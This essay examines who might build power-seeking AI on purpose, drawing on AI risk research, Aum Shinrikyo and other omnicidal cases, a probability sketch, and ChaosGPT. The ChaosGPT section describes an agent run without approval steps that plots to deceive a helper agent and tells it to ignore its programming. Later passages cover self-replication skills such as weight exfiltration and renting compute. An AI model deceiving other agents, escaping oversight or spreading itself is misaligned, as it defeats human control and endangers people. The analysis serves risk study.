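# People who would build power-seeking AI on purpose, and the technologists who welcome human replacement

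## What it means to build a power-seeking AI on purpose

Power-seeking AI is artificial intelligence that works to gain and keep resources, influence or freedom from shutdown. Most writing about it concerns accidents in which a company trains a system for some ordinary purpose, gets its goals slightly wrong, and then cannot correct the mistake because the system resists. Less has been written about people who might want such a system to exist. Some wish for mass death. Others believe that AI should take humanity's place, that it would run society better than people do, or that an intelligent machine has a right to its freedom.

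A deliberate builder is a person or group that knowingly makes or releases a power-seeking AI. The best-known attempt is ChaosGPT, a 2023 project that told an AI system to destroy humanity and made no progress. Whether a later attempt could succeed depends on how capable AI becomes and who can get access to it. The evidence on whether anyone would seriously try comes from terrorist history, published philosophy and remarks by technology executives.

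### Agents and power

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. For example, a program acts as an agent if it is told to arrange a trip and then compares fares, fills in forms and pays, but not if it only answers a question about train times. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) calls the underlying ability agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of how the world works. He adds a further condition, strategic awareness, which requires the model to be good enough to work out what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, plans very well but has no strategic awareness, because it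 models only the game.

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent reach many kinds of objective in a given setting, such as money, computing power, energy, skilled labour and influence over people. He defines misaligned power-seeking as "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" that its designers did not intend and that result from a fault in its objectives.

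Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs the electricity grid for two towns. The designers want it to supply both, but a flaw in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. This may seriously harm town B, but the problem is limited because nothing stops the operators from noticing and fixing it. The situation changes if the system hacks into outside computers to calculate better ways of serving town A, or resists when the operators try to take it off the grid. Carlsmith compares the first case to a nuclear spill, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, and the second to an opponent.

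The usual explanation for why a grid controller would do any of this is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate ones, such as surviving and acquiring resources. More computers would help a system supply town A, cure a disease or win at chess, and it could do none of these if it were switched off. Carlsmith's list of shared intermediate goals, taken from earlier work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, also includes keeping one's objectives unchanged, becoming more intelligent and developing technology.

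Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents can learn to seize useful objects without being rewarded for it. Researchers at OpenAI had two teams of agents play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers then learned to get over the barricades with a ramp, and the hiders learned to seize the ramp first and lock it away. Carlsmith, who recounts the experiment, cautions that the world was very simple, that it is unclear how much planning the agents did, and that the researchers seem to have designed the set-up to see whether tool use would appear.

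David Thorstad (2026) disputes the thesis in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He grants that power would help with a wide range of goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it, since an agent usually has several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would be useful to him, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad examines the leading informal argument and the best-known mathematical theorem for this claim and finds that neither establishes it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of how such behaviour might arise in training, takes the middle position that capable, goal-directed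 systems may find power useful under some conditions, and that researchers have to show which.

Thorstad's objection is a good one against the accidental route, but it has much less force against a deliberate builder. His imagined agent holds back because of the other things it values, and a builder who wants a hostile agent can leave those values out or train them away. Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, but its makers wanted it to refuse, so its answer offers little reassurance about a model built to be hostile.

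### When the maker wants it

Carlsmith's definition covers only power-seeking that designers did not intend. In a footnote he imagines Bob, whose only aim is to maximise the number of paperclips, building an AI called Fred with the same aim. Fred counts as fully aligned with Bob, whatever happens to everyone else. By the same reasoning, an AI that kills people because its maker wants them dead is not misaligned. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from unintended power-seeking alone at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised that estimate to more than 10 percent.

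Carlsmith raises a case that falls between the two routes. A designer may think a system is quite likely to seek power, not want it to, and release it anyway. Carlsmith classifies this as "unintended" but concedes that the classification is not very principled. Such a designer is close to being a deliberate builder. The difference is between strongly suspecting that the system will seek power and knowing it, which would be hard to establish from outside.

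Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts the ways an AI could become dangerous by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or through self-modification) and by whether it happens before or after deployment. Yampolskiy judged AI made malevolent on purpose to be the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because its maker can build in every fault that might otherwise arise by chance. He also noted that a small change might be enough, since a hacker could turn a search for cancer cures into a search for ways to cause cancer by reversing one sign in the formula that scores the system's performance.

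*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers deliberately gave an AI system a harmful goal. They took a system for designing non-toxic drugs and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. The system was not an AI agent and did not seek power, and making a weapon would take much more than a list of candidates. But the result did not require a failure of alignment, because the system did what the researchers set it to do.

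The best-known statement of the general argument is *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published in May 2023 by Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his part in inventing modern AI methods. Bengio argues that human-level intelligence in a machine is possible because brains are biological machines. A computer that could learn as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read far more than anyone could. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. He concludes that once the principles of superintelligence are known, someone could build a superintelligent agent whose goals do not protect human beings.

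Bengio argues that the fastest route to such an AI is a person with the skills and means to build it who wants to destroy humanity or part of it. He notes that anger at injustice, racial hatred, conspiracy theories, religious cults, sociopathy and psychosis already lead people to violence. The damage is limited because such people are fairly rare and a single person seldom has the means to kill on a vast scale. Public instructions for building a hostile superintelligence would remove the second limit. A nuclear bomb, by comparison, takes enormous capital and expertise to build and destroys one city or region.

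Success in alignment research would therefore not be enough. Careful developers could use a method for making superintelligent AI safe, but its discovery would not oblige anyone else to use it. Reliable methods for making an AI pursue its maker's aims might even help a hostile maker, who would otherwise risk getting a machine that did something else. Bengio's evidence was that users had found ways round ChatGPT's restrictions within months, and that freely available models let any hacker write their own instructions. This shows that a product's safeguards were weak in 2023, but not that a method for building a dangerous superintelligence would become public, which the argument depends on heavily.

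A reader raised a different weakness after the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, summarised the post in its newsletter. The reader pointed out that a rogue AI would have to defeat a future humanity with advanced AI on its side, not the humanity of 2023. Another replied that capabilities might jump quickly, leaving defenders little time to prepare, and that a defending AI has to be safe as well as strong, which could slow it down. Neither had evidence to settle the matter. A lone builder would presumably start with less computing power than a government or a large company, so the outcome depends largely on whether a weaker attacker can do irreversible harm before stronger defenders react. That seems possible with engineered diseases but is less clear in a contest for control of the world's computers.

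Official and technical documents now mention, usually in a single sentence, that deliberate human choices could lead to a loss of control over AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that humans could cause a loss of control by choosing to release highly agentic systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists both deliberate design choices and unintended behaviour as reasons an AI might work against oversight.

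The common term for the result is "rogue AI," meaning an AI agent that acts outside human control and against human interests, whether by accident or by its maker's design. The term can mislead because "rogue" suggests a servant that has turned on its master. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute complained of this to Scientific American in 2026, after AI agents had caused damage during security tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. A system built to seek power might obey its builder, at least at first, and still be rogue to everyone else. It might also escape the builder's control. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that someone with malicious aims would be inclined to give an agent ambitious goals and very little supervision, and they expect power-seeking to emerge under those conditions even if nobody asks for it.

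### Who might intend to kill everyone

Omnicide is the killing of all or almost all humans. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, offers a decision tree for classifying the ways AI could lead to it. If nobody intended to kill, the omnicide is unintentional. If somebody did, it is classified by whether the intention came from states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself, checked in that order. An event belongs to the first of these five categories that fits.

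They illustrate each category with a story:

- **Unintentional.** Robots win legal rights and become the main producers and consumers. Solar panels for machines earn more than farmland does, and most people starve without anyone having planned it.
- **States.** Governments write automatic "red lines" into their drone fleets, and one border violation sets off a chain of retaliation that no leader can stop.
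- **Institutions.** A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen, keeping the vaccine for its own staff as a bargaining chip.
- **Individuals.** Small groups rehearse the killing of humanity in simulated worlds, together with their AI assistants, until the plan works, and then carry it out.
- **The AI itself.** AI systems take control, build an economy that needs no people, and clear the remaining humans away as raw material.

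The company in the third story hoped to bargain, but most of humanity died. Critch and Tsimerman still class this as intentional. They borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who means to murder one person and also kills others is guilty of murder for each death. An attack aimed at one nation that killed nearly everyone would also count as intentional.

They describe four motives for these individuals. Some want justice for what they regard as unforgivable evils, such as past genocides, oppression or damage to the environment. Some like the idea of a fresh start in which AI without human flaws replaces humans. Some see human life as an endless cycle of unhappiness and want to end it out of pity. The rest want power over others and see killing everybody as the greatest form of that power.

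Of these motives, only the wish for a fresh start has anything to do with the merits of AI. To people with any of the other motives, AI is a weapon, and an obedient system that helped them design a disease would serve them as well as a power-seeking one, perhaps better. Omnicidal people therefore only partly overlap with people who would build a power-seeking AI on purpose, and evidence about the first group is only partly evidence about the second.

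The tree sorts possibilities, but Critch and Tsimerman do not say how likely any of them is. Their one historical example of people calling openly for human extinction is the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which they date to 1991. That movement asks people to stop having children, so it is poor evidence of a willingness to kill. Critch and Tsimerman also set aside extinction through falling birth rates. This omission matters here because it excludes the outcome sought by anyone who has no intent to kill but hopes that humanity will dwindle peacefully while AI carries on.

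### From belief to act

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that many groups may want to unleash AI or have it displace humanity. They say people might release powerful AI to act independently because they want to cause harm, are ideologically committed to technological acceleration, or believe AIs should have the same rights and freedoms as humans. They think such a release could be catastrophic even if nobody told the AI to hurt anyone.

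They offer a different kind of support for each part. On the desire to harm, they cite an estimate that sociopaths and psychopaths make up about 3 percent of the population, and they add that people who lose their livelihoods to automation may want revenge. Three percent of the world is some 240 million people, almost none of whom will attempt mass murder, so the figure is nearly useless as a measure of intent. Their better argument is that the number of such people hardly matters, because one is enough when many people have access to a dangerous technology.

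On rights, they expect people to grow attached to AI companions, and some to demand that the companions become autonomous. Yampolskiy had imagined a more direct version in 2015, in which activists who believe all intelligent beings should be free help an unsafe AI escape from the laboratory testing it. Such people would intend no harm, and they might not believe the system is dangerous, in which case they would not be deliberate builders.

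The part about acceleration has caused the most argument. Hendrycks and colleagues describe accelerationism as an ideology that seeks the fastest possible AI development and opposes restrictions on it, and they call the sentiment "alarmingly common" among leading researchers and technology leaders. Their evidence includes Google's co-founder Larry Page and the AI scientist Richard Sutton, who have both spoken of AI as humanity's successor. But that view differs from accelerationism as they define it. A person can want AI quickly because it might cure diseases and still be appalled by the thought of human extinction.

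Accelerationism is the view that technological change should be sped up and not restrained. Violent far-right groups use the same word for a separate doctrine, which holds that terrorism and disorder should hasten the collapse of society so that a white-supremacist order can replace it. Enthusiasm for fast AI development is no sign that a person holds this second doctrine.

Successionism is the view that AI should take humanity's place, even if humans then die out. Handover means giving AI final authority over society's decisions, with humans still alive and perhaps thriving. Someone might favour handover because they expect people to do well under it. Handover is a choice, unlike what safety researchers call passive loss of control, where competition and trust gradually lead people to delegate more until they can no longer oversee the results.

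All of these positions are open to academic discussion. Carlsmith says that he does not assume humans should always keep power, and that he is concerned with disempowerment that runaway systems impose. Thorstad mentions that one way to resist the argument for catastrophe is to suggest that humanity's replacements might be wiser and more numerous.

People who talk about human replacement hold at least five different attitudes toward it, and these are often confused in public debate. The invented statements below show the differences.

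| Attitude to human replacement by AI | What a person holding it might say |
|---|---|
| Predicting it | "Machines will probably push us aside this century, and I dread it." |
| Accepting it | "If our time is up, so be it. I wouldn't fight it." |
| Preferring it | "A world of better minds than ours would be a better world, even with no people in it." |
| Promoting it | "I spend my money and my working life on getting our successors here sooner." |
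| Intending harm to bring it about | "People won't step aside, so I will build the thing that removes them." |

A person can predict that AI will replace humans without wanting or promoting it, as many who campaign against advanced AI do. Many people also prefer outcomes that they do nothing to promote, and most who promote a cause would not kill for it. A quotation in which someone predicts replacement is therefore no evidence that they want it, and a sincere preference for it is weak evidence that they have any plan to bring it about.

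The last attitude is not the only dangerous one. Someone who preferred replacement, and thought a particular power-seeking AI a worthy heir, might release it without wanting to hurt anybody. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe roughly this person in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they write that some people who want humanity replaced may find the release of self-preserving AI desirable. They cite Hendrycks and colleagues as evidence that such people exist. They also describe operators who do not understand the size of the risk, and others who understand it but accept it for the profit or the damage they could do. An operator who releases such a system for profit may have no opinion about humanity's successors.

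## Aum Shinrikyo and others who wanted mass death

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, wanted to hasten the end of the world and had the money to try. In 1994 it killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto with the nerve agent sarin. On the morning of 20 March 1995, five members boarded separate trains on the Tokyo subway, dropped bags of sarin and left. Jean Pascal Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the Tokyo toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. Jonathan Tucker, in *Toxic Terror*, puts the injured at more than a thousand, presumably because the two count mild cases differently. Tucker thinks a conventional bombing would probably have killed more people.

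By then the cult had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. It had spent millions of dollars on weapons, and its senior members included a doctor and a man with doctoral training in virology.

### How a rich cult killed so few

Much of the evidence about the cult's weapons work comes from interviews with senior members, some on death row, which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reported in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, summarizes the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* and traces how the cult came to want an apocalypse. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, ran a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He first predicted a catastrophe that his followers could help avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about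 themselves. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent heavily on its candidates and won hardly any votes.

The violence grew just as gradually. In 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. The next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the murders and the later attacks. Bleek thinks each crime lowered their inhibitions about the next and made it harder for them to leave, since they were all implicated.

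The cult tried biological weapons before it turned to sarin. In 1990 members drove trucks around the Tokyo area spraying a liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin, an extremely strong poison. Their targets included the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. The cult had already tested the liquid on mice with no effect, and a member who reportedly slipped into a tank of it stayed healthy. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax that it hoped was deadly, but it had apparently used a harmless vaccine strain. Neighbours complained of the smell and the police took samples, but they did not test them until after the subway attack.

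Bleek thinks the cult's biological weapons most likely failed because it never obtained a dangerous organism. Even if it had, he thinks several other obstacles would probably have stopped it. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Richard Danzig, the former US Navy Secretary who led the interviews, said growing bacteria takes a feel for the work that comes only from practice, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. This difference helps explain why the cult succeeded with sarin but failed with biological weapons.

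Poor judgement mattered at least as much. Members also looked into plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and machines for causing earthquakes, and they bought land in Australia in the hope of mining uranium for a nuclear bomb. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the cult's engineering failures to fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological constraints and capricious leadership. The cult's decision to spray a city with a liquid that had not harmed a mouse fits that description. Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

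People could reasonably disagree about how reassuring the cult's failures with biological weapons are. Bleek knows of only two attempts outside governments to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, or to use anthrax. One was the cult's, and the other was the anthrax letters someone posted to American politicians and journalists in 2001. Two cases are too few to show what a competent group could do. Bleek also notes that repeated failure did not deter the cult, which tried other methods until one worked.

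### Palm Springs and the peaceful extinctionists

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, destroying the building and killing himself. Long Beach Post's *Washington man allegedly motivated by anti-life ideology charged* reports that four bystanders were hospitalized and later released. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025), attributes the attack to a belief that people should not be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist. According to *FBI arrests alleged accomplice in Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Bartkus allegedly left a manifesto that likened human life to a disease gripping the planet. Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, a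 copy of a Wikipedia article, lists among his beliefs efilism, named after "life" spelled backwards, which holds that life itself should end.

Prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park, with supplying the chemicals for the bomb. The two had met in online forums for anti-natalists, people who think it wrong to have children. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) says they bonded over the belief that people shouldn't exist. Park died in custody on 24 June 2025, before trial.

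Investigators found records showing that Bartkus had used an AI chat application to research explosives three days before Park came to stay with him in January. Federal authorities said the men had used it to help plan the attack but did not name the program, according to CNBC's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025). The public account does not establish whether the chatbot gave him any information he could not have found with a search engine. Bartkus used it as a source of information, but neither the motive nor, if the charges were right, the materials came from AI. Nothing suggests that he was interested in an AI with aims of its own.

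The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which asks people to stop having children, also thinks the world would be better without people, but its reason is the good of the natural world. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016), an early attempt to classify the people who might destroy the world, notes that the movement rejects violence and coercion. *The map of agents which may create x-risks* nevertheless puts it with the terrorist group ISIS in a category for those who are willing to end the world and lack only the technology. This is a mistake if "willing" means prepared to kill, because using a machine to kill everyone would violate the movement's principle that extinction must be voluntary.

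Anti-natalism does not imply violence either. A person can hold most of Bartkus's apparent beliefs about birth and consent, and argue for them, without hurting anybody. His case shows that such beliefs can accompany murderous violence, but not how often they do, because peaceful believers get little news coverage.

### Who would press the button

Torres proposes a thought experiment to distinguish people who would end the world from people who only sound as if they would. Suppose everyone on Earth had access to a doomsday button. Anyone who pressed it to cause human extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else to die. Governments don't meet both conditions, and neither do most terrorists, who want to change the world and expect their own side to live in it.

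Torres thinks some individuals would pass this test. The two teenagers who carried out the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School wanted both to kill and to die. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 to demand that people stop having babies, might have pressed a button that sterilised the whole species. These are guesses about what people would have done with a power they never had, and hating one's schoolmates is very different from hating everyone. Torres found no notable group that wanted both to die and to kill everybody. Members of Heaven's Gate, an American cult, killed themselves in 1997 but nobody else, and Aum's members expected to survive the apocalypse.

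The test is too strict for practical purposes, because a group that killed everyone except its own members would fail it despite having committed omnicide. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, give the example of RISE, a radical environmental group that hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the planet with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later sorted dangerous people by their aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, causing human extinction, or setting off a worldwide war, which was Aum's aim.

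These aims affect whether someone would want a power-seeking AI. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed people with bombs because he wanted to bring down technological society. An AI that keeps itself running with data centres and power stations is close to the opposite of that goal. Kallenborn and Ackerman make a similar point about RISE, which could not have used just any weapon because it needed the Earth to stay habitable. Environmentalists with aims like RISE's would have to trust a rogue AI to leave forests intact.

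Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three sorts of belief that could lead a group to seek the end of humanity or civilisation:

- **Destroying the world to renew it.** Aum belongs here, along with other apocalyptic sects. Only believers who think they must start the destruction themselves are dangerous, since the rest are content to wait.
- **Extreme environmentalism.** The manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front calls humanity a "virus" and a "cancer," and a contributor to a radical environmental journal in 1989 appealed for research on a virus that would kill only humans.
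- **Strong negative utilitarianism.** On this view morality is about reducing suffering, and ending all life would end all suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart described such a "benevolent world-exploder" in 1958, as an objection to the theory.

In 2023 they knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted the last of these. Bartkus came closer than most in 2025, although bombing one clinic falls far short of a plan to end humanity. Overall, they found that the ambitions of such people have always far exceeded their abilities.

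Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, give a much broader list that is specific to AI. They name eleven kinds of people and organisations that might create a malevolent AI: militaries, governments, corporations, villains who want to rule the world, hackers, doomsday cults, depressed people seeking "suicide by AI," psychopaths, criminals, people who deny that AI is risky, and unethical safety researchers who want to drum up funding. Only the cults and some of the suicidal people would have a reason to want human extinction. The psychopaths on the list want a place in history, so they need some people to survive. People who deny the risk would not count as deliberate builders. Pistono and Yampolskiy say that the number of people who might create a malevolent AI is important, but they do not estimate it.

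### The arithmetic of small numbers

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He imagines a world with different physics, in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Almost nobody would want to blow up a city, but in a large enough population a few people would, out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of cities would be destroyed. The danger depends on how many people have both the means and the motive.

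He also compares two weapons that would each take five moderately skilled people a year to make. If the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it were a disease that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. A power-seeking AI would resemble the disease if it could copy itself faster than anyone could shut the copies down. It would be more like the bomb if defenders could contain each release.

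A short calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose that N people have access to a dangerous technology, that a share q of them are willing and able to try to cause a catastrophe with it, and that each attempt has a chance s of succeeding. The chance that any one person with access causes a catastrophe is then qs, and the chance that this person does not is 1 − qs. If people act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − qs)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

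1 − (1 − qs)^N.

Among 10 million people, about ten would try if the share were one in a million. If each had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it would be about 63 percent. The table gives the results for other shares of the same 10 million people.

| Share willing and able to try | Expected number of attempts | Chance of catastrophe if each attempt has a 1% chance | Chance if each has a 10% chance |
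|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |

All of these inputs are invented. Nobody knows the true share to within a factor of ten, and an error that large can turn a remote risk into a probable one, so the calculation can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. It does show that rarity alone is not much protection once millions of people have access.

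The 3 percent estimate for sociopaths and psychopaths that Hendrycks and colleagues cite is a poor way to fill the gap. It is 30,000 times the share of one in a million. In the formula, it would mean 300,000 attackers among 10 million people, and a catastrophe would be practically certain even if each attacker had only a one in 10,000 chance of causing one.

The figure doesn't belong there. A person without much empathy or remorse has one less reason not to kill, but that doesn't give them a reason to want everybody dead. Someone who cares only about himself has good reason to keep the world going, since he lives in it. Bleek describes Aum's killers as people who joined for a sense of purpose and gradually became murderers, an account that doesn't depend on their having been psychopaths.

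If that is right, the share of willing people can change. Leaders like Asahara can raise it. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who replied to Bostrom, proposes lowering it by drawing people out of extremist movements. Access controls instead reduce the number of people with access. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that if building a superintelligence takes a huge data centre, the main worry is a radicalised insider. Suppose 10,000 people had that access, the same one in a million were willing, and anyone who tried had an even chance of success. The chance of a catastrophe would be about half of 1 percent. If a laptop were enough, millions of people would have access.

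The assumption that people act independently is also doubtful. Would-be attackers would probably rely on the same few AI models and face the same defences, so their attempts would tend to succeed or fail together. If the ten attackers with a 10 percent chance each all use one method that works for all of them or for none, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10 percent, not 65. Other links between people raise the risk. Bostrom expects an act of mass destruction to give other people the idea. Bartkus and Park found each other online, and one allegedly supplied what the other lacked.

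The calculation uses a single chance of success, but people who want to end the world may also be worse than average at difficult projects. The credulity that led Aum's members to follow Asahara toward an apocalypse also led them to hunt for earthquake machines. A group that murders people for trying to leave is unlikely to hear much honest criticism of its engineering. This weakness probably explains part of the historical record, and it is a reason to choose a low chance of success. But it is only a tendency, since the cult did make sarin. It would also protect us less against someone whose AI did the difficult work, as long as that person accepted the AI's reports that a plan had failed.

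Kallenborn and Ackerman find it somewhat reassuring that a catastrophe on this scale has so far needed a group. It is easy to imagine one person who wants everyone dead, but several such people who find and trust one another are much rarer. Aum fits this argument poorly because only about a dozen people had to be willing to kill. Ordinary members worked in the weapons plants, probably often without knowing what they were making. Someone with sufficiently capable AI agents might not need even that dozen, provided the agents did not refuse the work.

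## ChaosGPT and what the same attempt could do now

On 5 April 2023 an unnamed user posted a video to YouTube under the name ChaosGPT. It showed an AI agent working through instructions to destroy humanity, which it did not refuse. The video drew more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme.

The program was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a free project that had just become popular with hobbyists. Auto-GPT turns a chatbot into an agent by running it in a loop. The user gives the agent a name, a character and some goals, and the software passes these to a language model and prompts it for the next step. The model replies with its reasoning and a command, such as running a web search, saving a file or starting a second agent. The software carries out the command, adds the result to its notes and prompts the model again. Auto-GPT normally waits for the user to approve each command.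 ChaosGPT ran in "continuous mode," which skips this approval, and IFLScience reports that the user chose this mode despite the software's advice not to.

The user described the character as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI," according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Its five goals were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. Each goal came with a motive, such as the third, under which the AI "finds pleasure in creating chaos and destruction for its own amusement." The user explicitly set dominance and survival as goals, though instrumental convergence would lead one to expect a capable agent to pursue them anyway.

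ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons. It found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and saved the information. According to The Decoder's summary, its printed reasoning was that it needed more power before it could have such a weapon, that manipulating people was the best way to get power, and that it should do so within the law.

ChaosGPT also started a helper agent to do more research on weapons. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) recounts that the helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then drew up a plan to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. When this didn't work, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google.

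ChaosGPT's remaining option was Twitter, though reports differ on whether the idea of tweeting came before or after the helper's refusal. One tweet asked what would happen if ChaosGPT got hold of a Tsar Bomba, and another called human beings destructive and selfish and said they must be eliminated. The account had 19 followers when Vice looked. A few days later it was trying to recruit internet celebrities, and publicity eventually brought it more than 7,000 followers. By the end of the video, the two tweets were the program's only effect on the world.

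### Which model it was, and whether anyone meant it

Hendrycks and colleagues write that ChaosGPT appeared a month after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and "bypassed the AI's safety filters." This implies that it ran on GPT-4, but they give no source. The Decoder reported that it ran on the older and weaker GPT-3.5. The video's description mentioned OpenAI's paid service for programmers without naming a model. The confusion probably comes from Auto-GPT's publicity, which described the software as "driven by GPT-4," according to IFLScience.

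The evidence favors GPT-3.5 as the model behind ChaosGPT, but not conclusively. Vice identifies only the helper as GPT-3.5, and Auto-GPT could use GPT-4 for its main reasoning and GPT-3.5 for its helpers. Either way, ChaosGPT itself was a script and a folder of notes, and the model ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have ended it by closing one account.

Very little about the case suggests malice. A person who seriously hoped to kill everyone would have no obvious reason to film the attempt and put it on YouTube. The goals read like a cartoon villain's, and the program produced a rhyme about destroying humans night and day. The Decoder called the project a "macabre or entertaining experiment," depending on one's point of view. Its maker has not explained himself, so it is hard to tell whether it was a joke about fears of AI, a bid for attention or a warning. He was still technically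 a deliberate builder, because he knowingly told an agent to seek power.

Knowing that someone launched an agent as a joke would be less reassuring if the agent were capable. The calculation in the previous section included only people who want a catastrophe and would try to cause one, and there are presumably many more pranksters and provocateurs. Most of them would stop if they thought the agent might succeed, but some would misjudge its chances, particularly if they had seen many such projects fail harmlessly and had come to find them funny.

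Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the failure to the program's inability to make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. That seems right, since hardly anything else stood in its way. Twitter carried its messages, and the only resistance came from the helper, which refused a request for weapons research that did not include the villain persona. A model from the same company had complied when given that persona. The failure is evidence about the models of 2023, but almost none about how well the world would respond to a more capable one.

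### What an agent would need to survive and spread

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), a survey of the evidence, gives three conditions for losing control of an AI: it must have the ability to undermine human control, it must have a tendency to use that ability, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Most research on accidental loss of control concerns the tendency. Someone building a power-seeking AI on purpose can create the tendency with an instruction or some extra training, and the opportunity by connecting the AI to the internet, so the main thing they still need is the ability. The report acknowledges this deliberate route and describes the number of people with a motive to take it as very uncertain.

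**Long-term planning.** In February the same report judged that agents could not yet operate alone for as long as a loss of control would require. They consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and adapted badly to surprises. It also said that the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By late 2026 the judgement was already dated, as the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that the length of hacking task it could expect a model to complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing.

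A campaign to keep running on the internet would last much longer than a day. Suppose it took a working year, or about 250 working days. Getting there from one-day tasks would take about eight doublings, which is between four and five years if each doubling takes seven months, and less than three years if each takes four. This is only an extrapolation, and it may overestimate the agents, because a software task usually has a test that shows whether the work is right, while an agent in hiding would have people trying to disrupt its plans.

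**Money and computing power.** AISI's *RepliBench* has 86 tasks covering four parts of self-replication: getting resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of where they are stored, setting the model up on new computers, and staying there. The first five models AISI tested posed no credible threat but could do many of the steps. They could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and take weights from behind simple security. They struggled to pass providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

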